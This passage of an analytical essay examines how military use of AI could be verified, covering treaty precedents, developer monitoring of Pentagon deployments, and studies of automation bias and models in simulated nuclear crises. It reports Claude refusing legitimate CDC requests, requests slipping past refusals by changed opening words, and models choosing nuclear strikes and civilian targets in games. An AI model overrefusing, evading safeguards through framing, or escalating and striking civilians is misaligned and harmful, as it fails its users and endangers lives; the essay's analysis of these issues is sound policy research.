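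Hickey concludes that limits on weapons platforms are more practical than limits on models. He also proposes that governments test one another's models, following the example of the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. He is less hopeful about inspecting the software inside weapons, because the owner can replace the model after the inspectors leave.

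None of the four points would help an outsider in the missile-brigade example. Inspectors with full access would have found a general model with ordinary abilities summarising reports on a network built for that purpose, and they would have found the same at noon.

### Proposals to make military AI recognisable

Research since then has mostly looked for something physical to inspect. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, had already found no obvious nuclear precedent for checking how someone uses software. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, Baker nevertheless thinks verification might be manageable if it focuses on chips.

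Daley considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare any training run above a certain amount of computation. Data centres are large and visible, and chips could keep records that are hard to falsify. But the same cluster may serve a commercial product, intelligence analysts and a weapons programme, so a rival could also learn from the records how fast the country could expand its military computing. Daley therefore wants monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from other information, but considers this unproven against a determined state. Even if it worked, it would verify only the size of a training run, not how anyone later used the model.

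Other proposals address use more directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a rule against specialised military models might limit training on weapons data, but notes that narrow military tasks may need only small models, which are harder to monitor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips that could detect that they were controlling a military drone and lock themselves, an idea it calls speculative. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that general AI arms control is unlikely to succeed, but considers an agreement on superintelligence more promising, because its development would be easier to recognise and the technology would not yet have spread through the economy.

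Vaynman and Volpe have also moved on from their first advice. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes Vaynman and Volpe's plan for an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would agree to make military AI recognisable, for example with verifiable watermarks or separate hardware. Companies that complied could sell to governments at better prices and keep access to valuable markets.

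This would change the technology to make inspection easier, as the move to silos happened to do for missiles. But armed forces buy general models largely because everyone else uses the same ones, so the models have already been tested by millions of people and are cheap to adapt. A separate military line would lose some of that advantage. A country that wanted to hide a military use could also download an open-weight model and leave the watermark off. The plan seems more useful for reassuring rivals about systems a government is willing to show them.

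### What a supplier can see

Developers have a friendlier relationship with their customer than a rival government would, but they do not always see more of how the customer uses the system. Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements with the Pentagon show that a developer's view depends heavily on who runs the computers.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and makes users accept a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, keeps only part of this protection. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy is purely contractual, because Anthropic cannot enforce it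 technically or directly see what the Pentagon does with the model.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, but the company would have learned of a violation only if the Pentagon admitted it, someone leaked it or a contractor happened to mention it.

OpenAI chose a different arrangement, which it says will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer. The company runs classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into permitted and suspect, and can update them. Staff with security clearances work alongside the users. These are OpenAI's own claims, and no outsider has published a check of them.

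| What happens | Model handed over, as with Claude Gov | Developer-run cloud, as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|
| An officer asks the model to choose targets | The developer does not see it | A classifier could flag it |
| The model refuses a lawful request | The developer learns of it if the customer complains | The developer could find it in its own records |
| The developer wants to change a safeguard | It has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon tests and installs | It can update its classifiers |
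| A cloud model sends a target to a drone by radio | Not visible to the developer | The exchange may be visible, but not what the drone then does |
| A page written for one staff reaches another | Not visible to the developer | Not visible to the developer |

OpenAI also argues that a cloud service cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because that would need a model on the weapon itself. The argument is good when applied to drones whose radios an enemy is jamming. It is weaker for drones that stay connected, since the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person intervenes, not on where the model runs.

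The cloud arrangement gives a supplier more practical power than Anthropic had. If a classifier can block a request, the company that runs it can interrupt an operation, which is what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. The arrangement also recreates the inspectors' problem inside an alliance, because a developer that sees enough to enforce its rules also learns what the military is planning. Giving a few employees security clearances is a reasonable compromise, but those employees cannot tell the public what they see.

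The Pentagon is better placed than either company to tell which use is being made. It can know who typed a request, which unit they belong to and what happened afterwards, and on Claude Gov the risk scores stay with the Pentagon. For American rules on American forces, the harder problem is finding someone who has access to those records but does not answer to the officers being checked.

### The refusals at the CDC

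Safeguards that act on requests can also block people with legitimate reasons for asking. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused requests from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). This may be because the agency studies dangerous germs, so its staff have good reason to ask questions that would look alarming from a stranger.

According to the court, Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable in a way that suited the CDC's "mission and expertise". Nothing in the record suggests that the CDC thought the restrictions were malicious or was unhappy with the solution. During the later contract talks, Anthropic told the Pentagon that the problem was almost resolved.

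To solve this, the company evidently had to consider who was asking, because a legitimate scientist and a would-be poisoner may type the same words. That is easy when the customer is a known agency, but much harder when a model has only the user's own description to rely on.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) show in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* how unreliable such descriptions are. They wrote two requests to search a company's cloud storage for files containing passwords, copy them and erase the activity logs. The requests differed only in their opening words, but three leading models refused one and carried out the other.

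Linder and colleagues propose that developers judge requests mainly by their technical content, weighing the harm an action could do against its value to network defenders. They would also consider how often legitimate users make such a request. This would stop people from getting past a filter by lying about their purpose, but it could turn away honest specialists whose work is unusual, such as those at the CDC. It also has trouble with an attacker who divides a job into small, innocent-looking steps. The same would apply to a military user who asked for a list of vehicles, then their positions, then the nearest aircraft to each.

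### A hundred forbidden requests in a million

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose users send a million requests, of which 100 break the rules. A filter catches 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- It catches 0.95 × 100 = 95 forbidden requests and misses 5.
- It wrongly flags 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 permitted ones.
- Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, which is 0.9%, or about one in 106.

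The half-million people who use GenAI.mil nearly every day would reach a million requests by sending just two each. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each alarm, reviewing a day's alarms would take about 840 hours, or a full working day for 105 people. If the filter blocked requests automatically instead, nearly 10,000 people would have the CDC's experience every day.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

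| Assumption changed | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Filter wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 1% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
| A second, equally good filter rechecks every alarm | about 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 10,000 requests are forbidden instead of 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

The second filter helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two classifiers that both react to the word "anthrax" would flag the same scientists. The most direct remedy is to reduce false alarms, and better models may well do that. But a filter that requires stronger evidence before flagging a request usually misses more of the forbidden requests too.

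These invented numbers depend on the assumption that a request contains enough evidence to classify it. A request to design a nerve agent probably does. In the missile-brigade example, the request at six in the morning was permitted and nobody sent another at noon, so a filter would never detect the change of use, however well it classified prompts.

Somebody also has to decide how many misses and false alarms are acceptable, which is not a technical question. Daley recalls the early 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, so no instrument could have shown which was right. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

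### How treaties dealt with weapons that look alike

Arms control negotiators often faced weapons that outsiders could not tell apart. They developed three main solutions, none of which required knowing what a particular weapon was for.

One approach was to require a visible difference. Under SALT II, which the two governments signed but never brought into force, the United States added small curved fairings to the wing roots of the B-52 bombers that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could identify them. This works because rebuilding an aircraft is slow and the result is visible from space, but software has no physical exterior to mark. A digital fingerprint can prove that two copies of a model are identical, but not which copy a weapon is running at a given moment or what its operator has asked it to do. Visible differences could still help with the equipment around a model.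 For example, a government might build a launcher with no data connection through which a model could send it orders.

Another solution was to *count every weapon of a type* as the dangerous version. Under SALT II, if the Soviet Union had tested one missile of a type with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The treaty also counted every heavy bomber of the listed types towards the limits on nuclear forces, including those that flew conventional missions. Inspectors did not have to look inside the weapons, and ambiguous ones used up part of the country's allowance.

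Applied to AI, this would mean treating every general model on a classified network as if it informed nuclear decisions. Whether that is sensible depends on what the rule would then require. If every model had to be certified like a warning system, staff could not use one to draft a maintenance schedule without months of tests. If the only requirement were to attach a record of the model and its sources to every page, compliance would take little work, and nobody would have to predict which pages nuclear advisers would read.

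The most drastic solution was to ban a whole class of weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. Any such missile was a violation, so nobody had to determine which kind of warhead it carried. But both countries also gave up conventional missiles they might have wanted, while China, which was not a party, remained free to build them. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

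Even under this ban, inspectors had to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, the forbidden SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how this was done by measuring neutrons from the warheads. They argue that AI has no comparable physical measurement, and that attempts to read a model's purpose from its internal workings have not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

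A ban on all military use of general models would be as easy to state as the INF Treaty's rule, but large militaries are unlikely to accept one now that so much of their ordinary work depends on these models. The ban's scope would also be unclear. Scharre and Lamberth observe that "no AI" is a less clear rule than "no gas" because people disagree about what counts as AI.

A narrower class ban is easier to imagine, such as a ban on any data connection between a general model and nuclear launch equipment. A country's own inspectors could look for the connection without judging what the model was doing. Foreign inspectors would need access to some of the most secret equipment a state owns, and Vaynman and Volpe's theory suggests that a government would be more likely to allow this if the equipment were used only for nuclear weapons. Most systems in American nuclear command also serve conventional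 missions, so an inspection would expose much more than nuclear secrets.

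## Does advice from a machine amount to a decision?

A ban on connecting a general model to launch equipment would stop software from sending an order, but it would not cover an officer who sends the order because the model advised it. People who would reserve only the final decision for humans assume that the human weighs a machine's advice and sometimes rejects it. If people mostly accept the advice, a rule that lets AI advise but not decide protects very little.

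A machine's advice amounts to a decision when the person would have approved it whatever the evidence showed. Counting how often people agree with the machine cannot establish this. Suppose a model nominates 100 vehicles as targets and is right about 98 of them. An officer who checks each one against the original image approves 98, while an officer who approves everything without looking approves 100. Their records look almost the same, although only the first officer's answers depended on the evidence. To tell the two apart, researchers have to give people wrong advice on purpose.

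*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to discard a machine's advice when the evidence favours following it. Both tendencies can contribute to deaths. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents in which three people died. Horowitz and Kahn write in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) that the crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

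Wood and colleagues cite a philosophical defence of deferring to decision-support software under certain conditions. If the software is much more accurate than the officer, deferring may save lives, but the machine then effectively makes the decision. Whether people trust a machine too much is therefore a separate question from whether they still make the decision, and the experiments mostly address the first.

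### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to look. In most of these rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

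Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching on an AI's advice was 19% for the people least familiar with AI, 29% in the middle of the scale and 22% for the most familiar. Some of the advice was right, so switching was not always an error. There is also little data at the top of the scale for knowledge of AI, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

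Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where everyone could check the advice against a printed guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%.

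Those percentages understate the effect because they include the trials in which the advice was right. If about half the advice was wrong, the cadets followed about 8% of the wrong advice and the public about 18%. Kahn and colleagues get almost the same figures, 8.3% and 18.2%, from a statistical model that allows for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion is much more common than bias. This looks doubtful because their count seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. Four of the nine experimental conditions used an AI, so 236 cadets in five easy rounds would produce about 524 trials with AI advice, and the reported total is 516. If matching trials are included, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would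 count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

The gap between the groups may not be due to military training. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use, and the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but it cannot rule out every such difference. Another result suggests that the cadets were thinking about the source of the advice. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing as when its testing was unfinished, while the description made almost no difference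 to the public.

The test differed greatly from the situation of an intelligence staff reading a page written by a language model. The advice was a one-word verdict attributed to an algorithm, without fluent prose or reasons. The experimenters also measured only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and not errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The missing word in the missile-brigade example is closer to an omission, because nothing on the page prompts the nuclear advisers to ask whether the vehicle was only possibly a warhead vehicle.

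Better models may not help with this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

### How a threatened country sees the difference

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether people respond differently to a nuclear threat when a machine, rather than a person, controls the launch. They surveyed 117 members of the UK Parliament and two samples of the British public, one of 800 people and one of about 1,060. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes with missiles or strike aircraft. Some participants read that Putin would decide whether to launch, and others read that an AI system would launch automatically.

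In the first survey, people who read about the automatic system thought nuclear use was 12.3 percentage points more likely than did people who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying the threat (20% compared with 10.9%). The second survey and the survey of MPs used milder wording, and evidence for the effect was somewhat inconsistent across all three.

A leader who wants to frighten an opponent may therefore gain by giving up control, which is a reason to want a promise of human control before a crisis begins. But the participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automatic system was on. A real opponent could not easily tell whether an officer who formally approved a launch had weighed the machine's advice or merely passed it on.

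### When models play the leaders

The experiments on models replace the human with a program. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement.

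At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, the figure Peters cites when he argues for keeping the decision with humans. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the game's accident simulation raised to full-scale war. GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

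The games' design encouraged escalation. Every game produced a winner, some scenarios described an opportunity that might not come again, and in 86% of games simulated accidents made at least one move more escalatory than the player intended. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and no humans played them for comparison.

A larger study gives a much lower figure. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and put them to eight models as multiple-choice questions. They asked every version of each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, and chose to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

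Part of the difference between 95% and 2% arises because the first figure counts games and the second counts answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing on each turn, so an average game gave about 31 chances to use a nuclear weapon. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance, the share of games with nuclear use would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. Counting games instead of answers would then account for about half the gap. The rest presumably comes from differences in the models and the setting, since Payne's players faced an opponent that hit back and sometimes a deadline.

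Jensen and colleagues also measured how stable the answers were, which matters more for an adviser than the average.

| What changed in the escalation questions | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question, asked five times) | All five answers agreed for 43% of questions. For 24%, some answers were nuclear and others were not |
| The order of the five options | Small: models chose each position between 16.5% and 22.7% of the time, against an expected 20% |
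| Added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike | Three of the eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points |
| The country receiving the advice | Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States |

Some of the variation between countries may be reasonable because their nuclear doctrines differ, but variation in the answers to identical questions is harder to defend. A commander who asks once sees one confident answer and cannot know that the next would have been different. Staff could ask the same question ten times and show the commander the range of answers with almost no extra effort.

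*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose targets in 90 simulated conflicts. All three chose civilian targets, which the law of armed conflict forbids, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as a conflict went on. Drinkall's score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

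These are older models that nobody had adapted for military work, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. The differences between models are more informative, because a military's choice of model affects how much risk it takes on. Palantir replaced the model in Maven within months.

None of the three studies included a person who could reject what the model proposed. The danger from bad advice depends on how often a model gives it and how often people act on it. Payne, Drinkall and Jensen's team measured how often models give it. The aircraft experiments measured how often people act on it, but with a different kind of machine and a much simpler task, so multiplying the two rates would be meaningless. Jensen and colleagues list the study of people working with these models as future research.

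Payne found that in about 650 choices, no model selected any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. If a staff asked such a model to draft options, its list might not include a concession. Even a commander immune to automation bias could then weigh every option carefully and still be steered, because reviewing the listed options would not reveal the missing one.

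Drinkall distinguishes software that describes the battlefield from software that proposes what to do. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to draft operations plans and orders with language models, is an example of the second. A rule could treat proposals more strictly than descriptions. That would help with Payne's list, but the page about the missile brigade only describes, and it could still mislead the nuclear advisers.

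### Maven in the war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 is the largest test so far of AI decision support in combat. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, 20 people in one US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000 support staff. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* cites military sources who told the *Washington Post* that during the war AI was turning weeks of battle planning into real-time operations.

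According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That pace does not show whether anyone reviewed the strikes properly, because staff work in parallel and may have prepared much of the list before the war. Twenty people on twelve-hour shifts would have about 14 minutes for each target, and 200 people would have well over two hours. To judge the quality of the review, an investigator would need to know how many people reviewed targets and what each of them looked at.

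One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek reports that accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The deaths and the heavy use of Maven in the campaign are well established, but AI's contribution to this strike is still an allegation.

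Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, and said a human makes the final decision. His uncertainty is plausible, because Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon does with the version of Claude it supplies. But knowing that a human made the final decision tells us little unless we also know what information that person had and how old it was.

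Outdated intelligence can cause such a disaster without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after officials relied on maps and databases that did not show the embassy at its new address. AI could make such errors more common if it moves targets from an old database to an approving officer faster than anybody can check the dates. Finding out whether that happened at Minab would require Pentagon records showing how old the images were, who opened them, and whether the warnings reached the officer who approved the strike.

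### What a real review would require

Governments have responded to automation bias mainly by promising training and precautions. Under the Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, states should train personnel well enough to reduce the risk. Under the UN experts' draft of May 2025, they should detect, correct or mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". An outsider could hardly show that a government had failed to meet these standards. A more exact rule might depend on the time allowed for review, access to the underlying evidence, how often people override the machine, or whether an independent source confirms its advice.

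A minimum review time is the easiest rule to write. A command could forbid officers to approve a target within, say, five minutes of the software's nominating it, and the software's log would record any violation. But the log cannot show whether the officer spent those minutes thinking. The rule may also address the wrong problem. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases for suspected combatants and recommends them as targets, described reviewers who had only seconds for each decision. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect and that the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, slower reviewers applying the same threshold would have approved many of the same targets.

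Access to evidence is nearly as easy to write into a rule. The software could block approval until the officer has opened the original image or report and seen its date. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the designs that best reduce automation bias make people verify a result for themselves, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. The link should therefore lead to the radar report, not to the model's own explanation. But access alone is not enough. In the easier aircraft rounds, the public still followed wrong advice about 18% of the time, even though everyone could see all the evidence.

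Override rates are easy to count but hard to interpret. If a model is right 98 times in 100, a careful officer rejects two nominations, but a careless officer could reach the same rate by rejecting two at random. Requiring a certain rate would be worse, because officers would reject good targets to meet it. Commanders could learn much more by planting known errors in exercises and counting how many each officer catches. Airport security services do something similar by projecting images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. A rule could require officers to catch a set share of planted errors before they review real targets, and to requalify whenever the supplier changes the model.

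An independent source of information lets the reviewer check the machine's advice. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported American missiles, judged it a false alarm partly because the system showed only a handful, and he expected a real first strike to be enormous. That expectation did not come from the system. Similarly, if the intelligence about the Minab school was out of date, a recent image would have been more useful than extra minutes with the old file.

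The history of Lavender shows how easily a command can abandon such a rule. Computer Weekly cites two sources who told the *Washington Post* that the Israeli army had required two pieces of intelligence from humans to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that it dropped the requirement at the start of the war in Gaza. A soldier said the checks were first cut by half, and that his colleagues then sometimes skipped them altogether. Commanders are most tempted to drop a check when they have the most targets, which is also when they are likely to make the most mistakes. A rule would last longer if only someone outside the operation could suspend it and had to record the reason.

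The table applies the four tests to the nuclear advisers who read the missile-brigade page at noon.

| Test | What a rule could require | Would it catch the missing word? |
|---|---|---|
| Time to review | A minimum number of minutes before approval | Probably not: the advisers could study the page for an hour without learning that the analyst wrote "possible" |
| Access to evidence | Opening the original radar report before relying on the page | Yes, if they read it closely |
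| Rate of overrides | Catching a set share of planted errors in exercises | Only indirectly, by training advisers to look for lost qualifications. The page recommends nothing, so there is nothing to override |
| Independent source | Confirmation that did not pass through the same model | Probably, since another source might not show a warhead vehicle at all |

Access to evidence and an independent source are the best candidates for bright lines, because an inspector with the command's records could check both without judging how hard an officer was thinking. A minimum time is also a bright line, but time is a poor measure of attention. Planted errors measure attention best, though setting the pass mark would require judgment.

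Shanahan warns that a fast-moving crisis may leave leaders no time to ask what part AI played in the advice they receive. When a missile could land in ten minutes, the only useful check is one already built into the warning system, such as the requirement that satellites and radars confirm an attack separately.
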